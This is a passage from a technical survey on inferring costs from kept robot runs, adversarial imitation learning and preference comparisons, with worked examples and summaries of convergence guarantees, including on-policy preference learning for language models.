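Even in a deterministic environment, a neural network will not reproduce the kept runs exactly. Let $p$ be the robot's distribution before selection, $p'$ the distribution of the kept runs and $q$ the distribution after refitting. If the total variation distance between $p'$ and $q$ is $\delta$ and the costs span a range $R$, refitting can raise the expected cost by at most $R\delta$. The whole round is therefore certain to lower the expected cost if

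$$\mathbb{E}_p[C] - \mathbb{E}_{p'}[C] > R\,\delta.$$

In the first round of pairwise choice among three equally common trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2, the gain is 0.272 and the range is 2, so the round can tolerate a refitting error of up to 0.272/2 = 0.136. Later rounds can tolerate much less, because the gain shrinks with the variance of the cost, while the refitting error depends on the network and the number of kept runs and need not shrink. Eventually the guaranteed gain is smaller than the possible error, and progress may stall.

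Suppose the best runs cost 0, the rest cost 1, and each refit turns one run in a hundred from good to bad, the worst case for $\delta = 0.01$. Pairwise choice removes almost half of the remaining bad runs each round, so the process settles with about 2.2% bad runs. If bad runs cost only 0.1, selection is weaker and the process settles at 28%, but a robot that starts with more than 72% bad runs would get worse. At this cost, selection could not make up for a refitting error above 1.25% from any starting point.

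Small errors at each step can add up to such figures. If the refitted policy differs from the kept runs by 0.1% in total variation at every step, the difference over 100 steps can reach 9.5%.

Collecting more runs reduces the error slowly. For costs that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the divergence from the expert's trajectories to the learner's falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, provided that some cost in the class explains the expert. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, so the guaranteed bound on $\delta$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the standard deviation of the cost halves, the gain from selection falls to about a quarter of its previous value, and holding the guaranteed error below it takes about sixteen times as many kept runs.

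### Losing rare behaviour by chance

Exact copying permanently removes any behaviour that is missing from a batch. A behaviour that makes up 1% of the robot's runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100 samples.

Selection favours a rare behaviour that the user likes, but the behaviour can still disappear by chance. Suppose the best trajectory makes up 1% of the robot's runs, the user always prefers it to the others, and she makes 100 picks from random pairs in each round. She can expect to pick it twice in the first round, but has a 13% chance of not seeing it at all in that round. When later rounds are included, the best trajectory disappears permanently in about one loop in five.

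The loop can also eliminate one of two behaviours that the user likes equally. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem about the limit of the loop implies that trajectories of equal cost keep their relative frequencies, but this assumes unlimited batches. If each round keeps $N$ runs and two equally good routes have shares $x$ and $1-x$, the average of $x(1-x)$ is multiplied by $1 - 1/N$ each round. The shares drift at random until only one route remains. The probability that a route survives equals its starting share, so a route that the robot initially takes 1% of the time disappears in 99% of loops.

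Adversarial training may make such losses more likely. According to Jing and colleagues' first theorem, minimising the generator's loss also minimises $D(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the generator's distribution and $p$ is the one that the learned cost implies. If the generator drops a behaviour that makes up 1% of $p$ and keeps everything else in proportion, this divergence is only 0.01. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which would be infinite in this case.

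### Guided cost learning

The method of Jing and colleagues builds on *guided cost learning*, which Finn and colleagues developed to fit the maximum-entropy model when the cost is a neural network and nobody has a formula for the environment. The aim is to make the demonstrations as likely as possible, which means minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(\tau_i) + \log Z,$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the demonstrations. The first term pushes their cost down. The second pushes the cost of other trajectories up, since otherwise the learner could simply give everything a low cost. But $Z$ is a sum over all possible trajectories, which is far too many to calculate.

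Finn and colleagues estimate $Z$ by *importance sampling*. They draw trajectories from some distribution $q$ and average $\exp(-C(\tau))/q(\tau)$, so trajectories that $q$ rarely produces count for more. In the example with costs 0, 1 and 2, $Z$ is 1.50. A uniform $q$ gives estimates of 3.00, 1.10 and 0.41 from the three trajectories, which average to 1.50. If $q$ produces the best trajectory only once in a thousand runs, a batch of 100 will miss it 90% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 0.50. This is the same coverage problem as in rejection sampling.

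The ideal sampling distribution is proportional to $\exp(-C)$, but the learner does not yet know $C$. Finn and colleagues therefore alternate between updating the cost and updating the policy that generates the samples. The robot runs its current policy, the learner updates the cost with the new samples, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards lower-cost trajectories, with a limit on the size of each change. This guides the sampling towards the regions that matter most for $Z$. With small batches, they also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, the learner could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting the estimate of $Z$, and the loss could fall without limit. They tested the method in simulation and on real robotic manipulation tasks, including placing a dish gently in a rack.

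### A cost from the discriminator

The adversarial version replaces the estimate of $Z$ with a discriminator. Finn, Christiano and others first proposed it for whole trajectories. Jing and colleagues apply it to single state–action pairs. Fu and colleagues had made a similar change earlier because whole trajectories gave very noisy estimates. In Fu and colleagues' tests with 50 demonstrations, the trajectory-level method worked only on a simple pendulum.

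Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the kept runs, and $G(s,a)$ the probability that the generator takes action $a$ in state $s$. Jing and colleagues give the discriminator the form

$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c} + G}.$$

Dividing $1 - D$ by $D$ cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{1-D}{D} = G\,Z\,e^{c}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives their formula for the cost:

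$$c + \log Z = \log(1-D) - \log D - \log G.$$

When training succeeds completely, the generator behaves exactly like the kept runs, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. Then $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, the first two terms on the right cancel, and the recovered cost is $-\log G$, minus the logarithm of the policy. The cost function therefore contains no information that was not already in the policy. Fu and colleagues derive the same result in terms of reward and note that the recovered reward equals the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, after accounting for entropy.

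For a single decision, the negative logarithm of an action's probability under the policy is a correct cost, up to a constant. If the robot goes left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time, the costs are 0.31 and 1.31, and the maximum-entropy model implies the same gap of 1. Costs are harder to recover from a sequence of decisions, because a good policy also takes account of where each action leads.

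### Why the normaliser depends on the state

Jing and colleagues treat $Z$ as a single constant. At the optimum, $e^{-c}/Z$ has to equal the policy, whose probabilities add up to one in every state. The sum of $e^{-c(s,a)}$ over actions would therefore have to be the same in every state, which is not true of most costs.

For example, suppose a robot stands in front of two doors, and opening either one has cost 0. The left door leads to room A, where the only action has cost 3, and the right door leads to room B, where the only action has cost 0. The sum of $e^{-c}$ over the available actions is 2 at the doors, about 0.05 in room A and 1 in room B, so no single constant works for all three.

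Under the maximum-entropy model in a deterministic environment, the policy satisfies

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) = c(s,a) + V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) = -\log \sum_{\tau \text{ from } s} e^{-C(\tau)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the sum runs over all ways of continuing from $s$. The formula thus recovers the true cost of a step plus a term for the change in prospects. Along a complete run, the changes add up to a constant:

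$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = C(\tau) + \log Z.$$

If the starting state is fixed, the recovered cost ranks whole trajectories correctly, but how it divides each trajectory's cost among the steps depends on the environment.

In the example, the robot goes right 95.3% of the time. The recovered cost is 3.05 for the left door and 0.05 for the right one. Both rooms have a recovered cost of zero because the robot has no choice once it is inside, so room A's cost now appears at the door that leads to it.

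Treating the normaliser as constant causes a second problem when runs differ in length. The formula used by Jing and colleagues adds $\log Z$ at every step, so a run of 200 steps receives twice as much of it as a run of 100. $\log Z$ can therefore affect policy optimisation, although Jing and colleagues argue that it has no effect because it is constant. If $\log Z$ is positive, the robot can lower its total cost by ending the run early, and if it is negative, by prolonging the run. This problem can arise in tasks like the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d, where a run ends when the robot falls.

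### Costs that do not transfer

When the robot already has a good policy, the main reason to learn a cost is to use it in a new setting. Suppose a builder swaps the two rooms, so that the left door now leads to the free one. A robot trained on the true cost would go left 95.3% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.14. A robot trained on the recovered cost would still go right 95.3% of the time, into what is now the expensive room. Its expected cost would be 2.86, compared with 1.5 for choosing a door at random.

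Fu and colleagues trace this failure to a 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, does not change the optimal policy. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour in one environment therefore fit the true reward and these altered versions equally well. A learned reward that depends on the action but not on the next state has the consequences of each action built in, so it becomes wrong when the environment changes those consequences.

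They address this by making the learned reward depend only on the state and training a separate function to absorb the change in prospects. They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and every pair of states is connected, either directly or through a chain of direct connections. Two states are directly connected if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state. The two rooms are directly connected because both doors open from the same place. To explain the robot's preference for the right door, a cost that depends only on the state must make room A 3 units more costly than room B, so it stays correct when the rooms swap places.

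In small random environments with 16 states, the restricted method recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed the effects of the actions, a policy trained on this reward was optimal, while one trained on a state–action reward was only slightly better than random. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Trained on the learned state-only reward, the altered robot turned round and crawled forward on its hind legs. It scored 130, less than half the 316 it scored when trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored $-59$.

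Restricting the reward to states has drawbacks. In ordinary imitation on Half-Cheetah, with no change of environment, the method scored 1,840 with a state–action reward and 892 with a state-only one. A state-only reward also cannot penalize effort if effort depends on the action. Jing and colleagues use a state–action cost, but they tested it only by the robot's performance in the training environment, and a cost like the one in the two-door example would pass that test.

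### What researchers have proved about adversarial imitation

Jing and colleagues cite the standard result that adversarial training has its global minimum where the generator matches the data. Their two theorems relate the minimum of their losses to that of the losses in guided cost learning. None of these results shows that training the networks alternately will reach the minimum.

Researchers have proved more when the cost is a linear combination of known features. The min-max problem is then convex in the weights, so every local minimum is global. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, and that in the deterministic case no method can do much better. However, they measure the error by how strongly each combination of weights affects behaviour, so the guarantee does not cover combinations that have no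 effect on the policy in that environment. Maximum likelihood loses convexity when the environment is random, because of the luck term.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that works without prior knowledge of the environment. In each episode, the method plans with optimistic estimates of the value of poorly explored actions, runs the resulting policy once, and updates the reward that separates the learner from the expert. It penalises large rewards and policies that move far from a reference policy. After $K$ episodes with $N$ demonstrations, the error is of order $1/K + 1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the expert's policy is stochastic.

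The table compares guarantees that Zhou and colleagues collected. It gives the number of demonstrations and trial runs needed to bring the stated error below $\epsilon$, omitting constants and run length.

| Method and setting | Error measured | Demonstrations | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, deterministic expert | Expected cost | $1/\epsilon$ | None |
| Copying, random expert | Expected cost | $1/\epsilon^2$ | None |
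| Min-max with linear rewards, known environment | Trajectory divergence | $1/\epsilon$ | None |
| Earlier adversarial methods, random expert | Expected cost | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Adversarial with both penalties, random expert | Penalised objective | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

The method in the last row needs twice as much data to halve the error, while earlier adversarial methods need four times as much. But the rows use different measures of error. Zhou and colleagues bound the distance from the solution of the penalised problem, which is a compromise between the expert and the reference policy when the penalties are fixed. Weaker penalties would bring that solution closer to the expert, but the fast rate applies to fixed penalties. Their guarantee is also for a policy drawn at random from all $K$ episodes, while the hidden-cost method returns its latest generator.

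The table omits the length of the runs, which can matter as much as $\epsilon$. For one standard class of environments, a review in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a bound on the number of trial runs that grows with the fourth power of the length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 16.

The method of Zhou and colleagues requires a convex class of rewards, which a neural network discriminator generally does not provide, so the guarantees for such networks are much weaker. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its reward updates approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the fit may not be the best. It describes this as the strongest guarantee available without convexity. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) points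 out that ordinary gradient steps cannot ensure that the fit improves every time. In its non-adversarial method, the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls, provided that the learner computes the exact best policy for each new reward.

The adversarial guarantees could in principle replace the condition on $R\delta$. If the class of rewards includes the user's cost, a bound on the gap in expected cost is enough to show that a round keeps its gain, even if the trajectories differ in other ways. However, the kept runs usually come from a robot that acts randomly, so the faster rate for deterministic experts does not apply. All the guarantees in the table also assume that some policy produced the demonstrations in the same environment, which is not true once a user selects the lucky runs.

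## What comparisons reveal about a cost, and how quickly

Inferring a cost from only the runs a user kept also requires knowing how often the robot produced each run before the user chose. A learner that keeps the rejected runs as well does not need this information. Each choice is then a comparison with a winner and a loser, and the learner can fit an explicit cost to these comparisons. Researchers have proved more about this approach than about selection loops, including how many comparisons the learner needs.

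### The comparison likelihood

Suppose a user has compared $n$ pairs of trajectories, and in pair $i$ she preferred $\tau_i^+$ to $\tau_i^-$. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the cost function that makes her answers most likely is the one that minimises

$$L(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(C(\tau_i^+) - C(\tau_i^-)\big)\Big).$$

A term is close to zero if the rejected trajectory has a much higher fitted cost than the preferred one, and large if the fitted cost ranks them in the wrong order. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general form of this likelihood, in which any increasing function can replace the logistic one.

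If the user prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the costs of A and B is $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99. If she prefers A every time, a larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap fits best. Learners therefore cap the costs or penalise large values.

In the formula, the user's choice between A and B depends only on their costs, not on how often the robot produces each. The learner can therefore distinguish a user who chooses by cost from one who picks at random. If two runs differ in cost by 2, the first user chooses the lower-cost run 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the second.

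### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to every trajectory's cost does not change the differences between them, so costs of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same answers as costs of 5, 6 and 7. This is harmless when the robot only has to choose among those trajectories. But a constant added to every step can do harm, as $\log Z$ can in the adversarial method, when the robot's full runs vary in length, and it cannot be detected by comparing clips of equal length. Suppose ordinary walking costs $-0.5$ per step, and a person compares only ten-step clips. Adding 1 to the cost of every step makes walking cost $+0.5$ but fits her answers equally well, because it adds 10 to the cost of every clip. With the true cost the robot would keep walking, but with the fitted one it would do better to fall over at once and end the run.

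Each group of trajectories that the user never compares with the others can also have its own unknown constant. If she compares kitchen runs only with kitchen runs and garden runs only with garden runs, her answers do not show whether the kitchen runs are better than the garden runs.

Comparisons can't separate the scale of the costs from the noise in the person's choices. A cost gap of 1 at a temperature of 1 and a gap of 2 at a temperature of 2 both give a 73% chance of choosing the better trajectory. The trajectories rank the same either way, so a robot looking for the lowest-cost one doesn't need to know the scale. But doubling the costs makes the maximum-entropy distribution favor low-cost trajectories more strongly, as lowering the temperature does. The scale also matters if an engineer wants to add a known cost, such as energy use, to the learned one.

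If a user never made mistakes, her comparisons of three separate trajectories would show only the order of their costs. Her answers would be the same whether the costs were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. Random mistakes give information about the size of the gap between two costs because they are more common when the gap is small.

Whole-run comparisons depend only on each run's total cost, so they may not show which step the cost comes from. If a robot bumps a table every time it takes a shortcut, and never otherwise, then a cost of 2 for the shortcut and 0 for the bump fits the comparisons exactly as well as 0 for the shortcut and 2 for the bump. If somebody then moves the table, the first assignment makes the robot avoid the shortcut even though it is now harmless.

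Comparisons of shorter clips can reveal the shift of cost between steps in the two-door example. The shift cancels out over complete runs with fixed start and end states, but not over clips with different start and end states. This works only if the user judges what happens during the clip and ignores whether the robot ends up well placed for what comes next.

Comparisons contain no direct information about trajectories that the user never saw. Suppose she has compared A and B, with costs 0 and 1, and the fitted network gives an unseen trajectory C a cost of $-3$. A robot choosing among the three with the maximum-entropy model would pick C 94% of the time. If C really costs 5, the robot's expected cost would be 4.7. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the learner can generalise to new trajectories, but only along features that differed within the compared pairs. If both trajectories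 in every pair had the same speed, the comparisons would not constrain the weight on speed.

### Learning from slightly better trajectories

In the coactive method of Jain and colleagues, the user's improved trajectory is the winner and the robot's proposal is the loser. They assume that the user's cost is $C(\tau) = w^*\cdot\phi(\tau)$, where $\phi$ is a list of known features and $w^*$ is her unknown list of weights. In terms of cost, if the robot proposes $\tau_t$ in round $t$ and the user improves it to $\bar\tau_t$, the update is

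$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(\tau_t) - \phi(\bar\tau_t).$$

Features that her correction reduced become more expensive. For the guarantee, her improvements must close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the best trajectory $\tau_t^*$ on average, apart from a shortfall $\xi_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\tau_t) - C(\bar\tau_t)] \geq \alpha\,[C(\tau_t) - C(\tau_t^*)] - \xi_t.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no shortfall, a user whose robot is 10 units from the best trajectory has to improve it by only 2. The expected average regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

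$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t.$$

The proof bounds the length of $w_t$, which starts at zero. The robot proposes the trajectory with the lowest cost under its current weights, so $w_t\cdot(\phi(\tau_t) - \phi(\bar\tau_t))$ is never positive. If the features have length at most 1, the squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 4 per round, and after $T$ rounds the length is at most $2\sqrt{T}$. The user's total improvement in true cost equals $w^*\cdot w_{T+1}$, so it is at most $2\|w^*\|\sqrt{T}$. By assumption, this improvement is also at least $\alpha$ times the total regret, minus the shortfalls. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound.

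One step of the proof requires the robot's proposed trajectory to have no higher a cost under the current weights than the trajectory the user prefers. This always holds when she picks a better trajectory from the robot's ranked list. It can fail when she pushes the arm by hand, because the planner may never have considered the resulting trajectory, which might already have a lower cost under those weights.

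Halving the regret bound takes four times as many rounds. A user who closes a tenth of the gap to the best trajectory needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as one who supplies the best trajectory every time. Persistent bias keeps the bound above zero. If the shortfall averages 0.1 and $\alpha$ is one half, the bound never falls below 0.2. The bound applies to the average over all rounds, so it does not guarantee that the latest trajectory is good.

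Jain and colleagues compared this update with a method that treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. Their method averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds on a ranking score where 1 is perfect, while the other averaged 0.45, because corrections that are only improvements conflict with each other when treated as ideal. They also had five people train a two-armed Baxter robot on ten checkout tasks, which took about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. Two of the five rated trajectories trained by other people higher on average than their own, so the study is better evidence that the method is quick to use than that it captures individual taste.

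### Cutting away possible weights

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) set out to find the weights themselves, because regret can vanish while the weights are still wrong. The user watches the robot move and indicates a direction, such as "left", without saying how far. They assume that her correction is within 90 degrees of the direction in which her true cost falls fastest. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, however close the robot is to the trajectory she wants. Corrections that also specify a distance are harder to get right. For example, if the cost is $x^2$ and the robot is at $x = 0.1$, any push to the left is in the right direction, but a push of more than 0.2 increases the cost.

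Each correction gives a linear inequality that the true weights must satisfy. Its boundary passes through the robot's current guess because the robot has already minimised the cost under that guess, so no small push would lower that cost further. The learner discards every weight vector on the wrong side of the boundary. Its next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Any valid correction removes at least $1/r$ of the region's volume, where $r$ is the number of weights.

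For four weights, the guaranteed reduction is therefore a quarter of the volume per correction. To shrink the region from a box with sides of length $2R$ to the volume of a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$, the method needs at most

$$\frac{r\log(R/\epsilon)}{-\log(1 - 1/r)}$$

corrections. With $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 55 for four weights but nearly 39,000 for 100 weights, since the number grows roughly with $r^2$.

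A guess can be far from the true weights even when the volume is small. In two dimensions, a strip of length 10 and width 0.001 has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1, but a guess at the strip's centre could be off by 5. Such a strip can arise if every correction concerns the same combination of weights. Jin and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as an indication of the distance to the true weights. Their theorem does not prove this, but the guesses converged to the true weights in their simulations of a pendulum and a two-joint arm.

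The pendulum example also shows that low regret is weak evidence of a correct cost. Jin and colleagues ran a coactive-style update with simulated corrections of three sizes. With the middle size, regret and trajectory error both went to zero, but the weights settled on the wrong values. With corrections 25% larger, regret rose sharply again after 30 rounds, apparently because the corrections overshot.

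Seventeen people then taught a simulated robot arm and a simulated quadrotor through a keyboard, playing five rounds of each game with each method. With directional corrections, 98% of the arm rounds and 94% of the quadrotor rounds succeeded, compared with 80% and 82% when the length of a key press set the size of the correction. Successful rounds took an average of three to four directional corrections, compared with 11 or 12 corrections under the other method. For the arm, which had five weights, four corrections are guaranteed to remove only 59% of the volume of possible weights. The players therefore probably succeeded well before the robot had estimated the weights precisely, because many different sets of weights steer the arm round an obstacle.

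### When some answers are wrong

Cutting is efficient because it never reconsiders a discarded cost, but this also means that a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true cost. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before each cut. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, instead collect comparisons in batches and decide each cut by a vote within the batch. Their method also works with neural networks, for which the set of remaining costs has no simple shape, so it keeps a sample of networks that fit the answers so far. The user compares only pairs on which these networks disagree.

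Xie and colleagues prove that, when every answer is correct, the number of comparisons needed to bring the prediction error below $\epsilon$ grows roughly with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The number also depends on the complexity of the class of costs and on how quickly the remaining costs come to agree. The error is the share of comparisons whose outcome the learned cost predicts wrongly, so a cost that ranks trajectories correctly has no error even if the gaps it assigns between them are wrong.

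To tolerate mistakes, the experimenter chooses a share $\gamma$ of wrong answers to allow in each batch. The method then keeps every cost that agrees with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ of the batch's $N$ answers, rounded down. If the share of wrong answers never exceeds $\gamma$ in any batch, the method always keeps the true cost. This does not show that it eliminates the other costs, and the bound on the number of comparisons applies only when every answer is correct.

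The condition is hard to meet because it must hold in every batch. If a user gets each answer wrong independently with probability 20%, a batch of ten contains more than two mistakes 32% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.2$, which allows two mistakes per batch, the true cost has only a 2% chance of remaining a candidate after ten batches. Allowing four mistakes per batch raises this chance to 72%, but each batch then rules out fewer candidate costs.

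In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a program answered according to the true reward and then flipped a chosen share of the answers in each batch. With no flips, a simulated walker scored 459 with their method and 444 with a standard method based on the Bradley–Terry likelihood. With 30% flipped, the scores were 417 and 277. A controller that knew the true reward scored 473. Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the true share of flips. When they set it to 30% for a true share of 20%, the walker did about as well, but setting it to zero made performance much worse.

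### Learning a policy from trajectory comparisons

The guarantees so far do not cover how a robot should explore an unknown environment. According to Kang and Oh's review of this problem, Saha and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both prove bounds on regret and on the number of samples when the preference is linear in known trajectory features. Their algorithms search for two policies whose average features differ most in the directions where the learner is least certain. There is no known efficient way to find such a pair in general. Wu and Sun avoid this search with a randomised algorithm that still has a regret bound.

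Kang and Oh work on the offline version, in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and comparisons and cannot ask for more. The learned policy may favour unseen trajectories because the fitted cost happens to be low there. Earlier methods protected against this by optimising for the worst cost among all those that fit the data well, and Zhan and colleagues' version requires three nested optimisations. Kang and Oh turn the problem into a game in which one player chooses a policy to lower its expected cost relative to the policy that collected the data, while an opponent changes the cost to make the chosen policy look as bad as possible. The opponent is penalised for changing the differences in cost between trajectories in the data.

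The penalty does not apply to trajectories that are absent from the data, so the opponent can assign them costs as high as the class of cost functions allows. In the earlier example, the robot would no longer choose the unseen trajectory C just because its fitted cost is low. Comparing the policy with the one that collected the data also removes the unknown constant, which cancels in the difference.

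Kang and Oh prove a sample bound for this approach when the data cover the trajectories of the policy they want to match. They also assume that the choice curve is never too flat. When the cost gap between two trajectories is large, answers are almost certain and give little information about the gap's exact size. For the logistic curve, one divided by the slope is about 150 at a gap of 5 and 22,000 at a gap of 10.

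### Resampling from the improved policy

A learner that can ask for new comparisons may choose its questions more cleverly or simply take them from its latest policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that the simple approach can already be fast. They study language models, where a trajectory is one complete answer $a$ to a prompt $x$. The target is the usual solution of the penalised problem, with a base model $\pi_0$ as the prior:

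$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\exp(-C(x,a)/\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the strength of the penalty. Turning this formula round, any policy $\pi$ implies the cost $-\gamma\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct Preference Optimization puts this implied cost into the comparison likelihood and adjusts the policy until it fits. The constants cancel because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

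In the offline version, all pairs come from the base model. In the on-policy version, the current model writes two new answers to each prompt, an annotator chooses between them, and the learner fits the policy to this new batch. The base model stays in the formula in every round.

The number of comparisons needed depends on coverage, which Kim and colleagues measure by how much the answers' features vary. The coverage number is the smallest $\mathcal{C}$ such that, for every combination of features, the variance under the target is at most $\mathcal{C}$ times the variance under the sampling policy. A lower number is better. Suppose there are only two answers and the target gives each half of the time. If the sampling policy gives one of them only 1% of the time, the coverage number is about 25. Only 2% of its pairs contain both answers, compared with 50% of pairs from the target, so it needs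 about 25 times as many pairs to learn the same amount.

Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to $n$ pairs from the base model can bring the error in the policy's parameters below the order of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}/n}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least about $\mathcal{C}/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. More comparisons reduce the error, but later ones are no more informative than the first.

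Resampling changes the coverage. If the current parameters are within a distance $r$ of the target's, one round brings them within a new distance $r'$, where

$$r'^2 \approx \text{constant}\times\frac{\mathcal{C}(r)}{n}$$

with high probability, and $\mathcal{C}(r)$ is the worst coverage number at distance $r$ or less. A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch is more informative. To see the effect, set the constant to 1 and let $\mathcal{C}(r)$ be $e^{2r}$, an upper limit that always holds. With batches of 100 comparisons and a starting distance of 3, the guaranteed distance falls to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 in five rounds. A learner that kept sampling from the starting policy would need about 31,500 comparisons instead of 500 for the same guarantee.

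The batches must be large enough for the first round to help. With only 40 comparisons per batch, the bound after one round would be 3.18, worse than the starting distance. Above the threshold, the error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. If the target's parameters are at most $R$ from the base model's, the total number of comparisons is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; \mathcal{C}(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

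up to further logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues describe this as an exponential improvement, which is true of the factor that multiplies coverage. The term $1/\varepsilon^2$ remains, but it no longer multiplies the coverage number. With $\mathcal{C}(R) = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 39,000 comparisons on-policy and a million offline. For an error of 0.01, the figures are 250,000 and 100 million, and the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term now dominates the on-policy total.

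The middle rounds need the fewest comparisons. In the simplified example, a batch needs more than 45 comparisons to make progress from a distance of 3, more than 7 from a distance of 1, and more than 122 from a distance of 0.1. Coverage limits progress at the start, and random error limits it at the end. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage changes with distance, Kim and colleagues show that shrinking the batches and then finishing with a single large batch removes the extra logarithmic factor.

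Drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution removes the dependence on coverage. The fixed distribution is calculated in advance so that every combination of features varies enough. Two rounds are then sufficient, but the calculation has to consider every prompt and every possible answer.

### The assumptions and the experiments

The proof requires the annotator's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. If the annotator has other preferences, the model learns those instead. The policy must have the form $\pi_0\exp(\theta\cdot\phi)$ after normalisation, with known features $\phi$, and some value of $\theta$ must give the target exactly. Every combination of features must vary under the target, and the coverage number must not change too irregularly with distance. Rewards must be bounded, or the constants can grow exponentially with their range.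 Each trajectory is a single choice of a whole answer, so no random events in an environment can interfere.

In the first experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise posts. A larger reward model supplied the preferences, and another language model judged the results. The on-policy version improved over five rounds. The offline version trained five times on the pairs from the first round, but its gains levelled off early and partly reversed.

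In the second, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. The starting model won 32.0% of comparisons against a reference model, after correcting for answer length. Three rounds of on-policy training raised this to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes over the offline pairs reached 41.3%. The offline model did better on a truthfulness test, scoring 57.2 against 55.5. A reward model again replaced people, so the experiments suggest that fresh comparisons help but do not test how people choose.

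Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in a known reward and penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the base model. If each round finds the exact solution, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(-KC/\gamma)$, which collapses onto the best answers just as repeated selection does. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues regard the fall as confirmation, but it is less than one percentage point. They also used a much weaker penalty in the first round than in later ones, so with exact solutions the first round would have had 10,000 times the effect of the fourth. The late decline therefore does not closely match the predicted build-up.

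Their remedy subtracts the reward that the current policy already implies. In the full version, each round trains on the target cost minus the policy's implied cost, which is the hidden cost of Jing and colleagues, recomputed every round. A program can calculate this if it has both a reward model and the policy's probabilities, but a person watching a robot cannot. With a much weaker version of the correction, the win rate rose every round and reached 44.1% in the fifth.

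### What the stronger guarantees require

The table compares the main guarantees. Constants and secondary logarithmic factors are left out.

| Method | Feedback | Main assumptions | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | A slightly better trajectory | Linear cost; improvements close a share $\alpha$ of the gap | Average regret | $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ after $T$ rounds |
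| Jin and colleagues | A direction | Linear cost with $r$ weights; known dynamics; valid directions | Volume of possible weights | Shrinks by at least $1/r$ per correction |
| Xie and colleagues | Comparisons | No wrong answers; class contains the true cost | Error in predicting answers | About $\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons |
| Kim and colleagues, offline | Comparisons from the base model | Exact Bradley–Terry answers; worst case | Policy parameters | No faster than $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}/n}$ |
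| Kim and colleagues, on-policy | New comparisons every round | Exact Bradley–Terry answers; class contains the target | Policy parameters | Geometric, down to about $R/\sqrt{n}$ for batches of $n$ |

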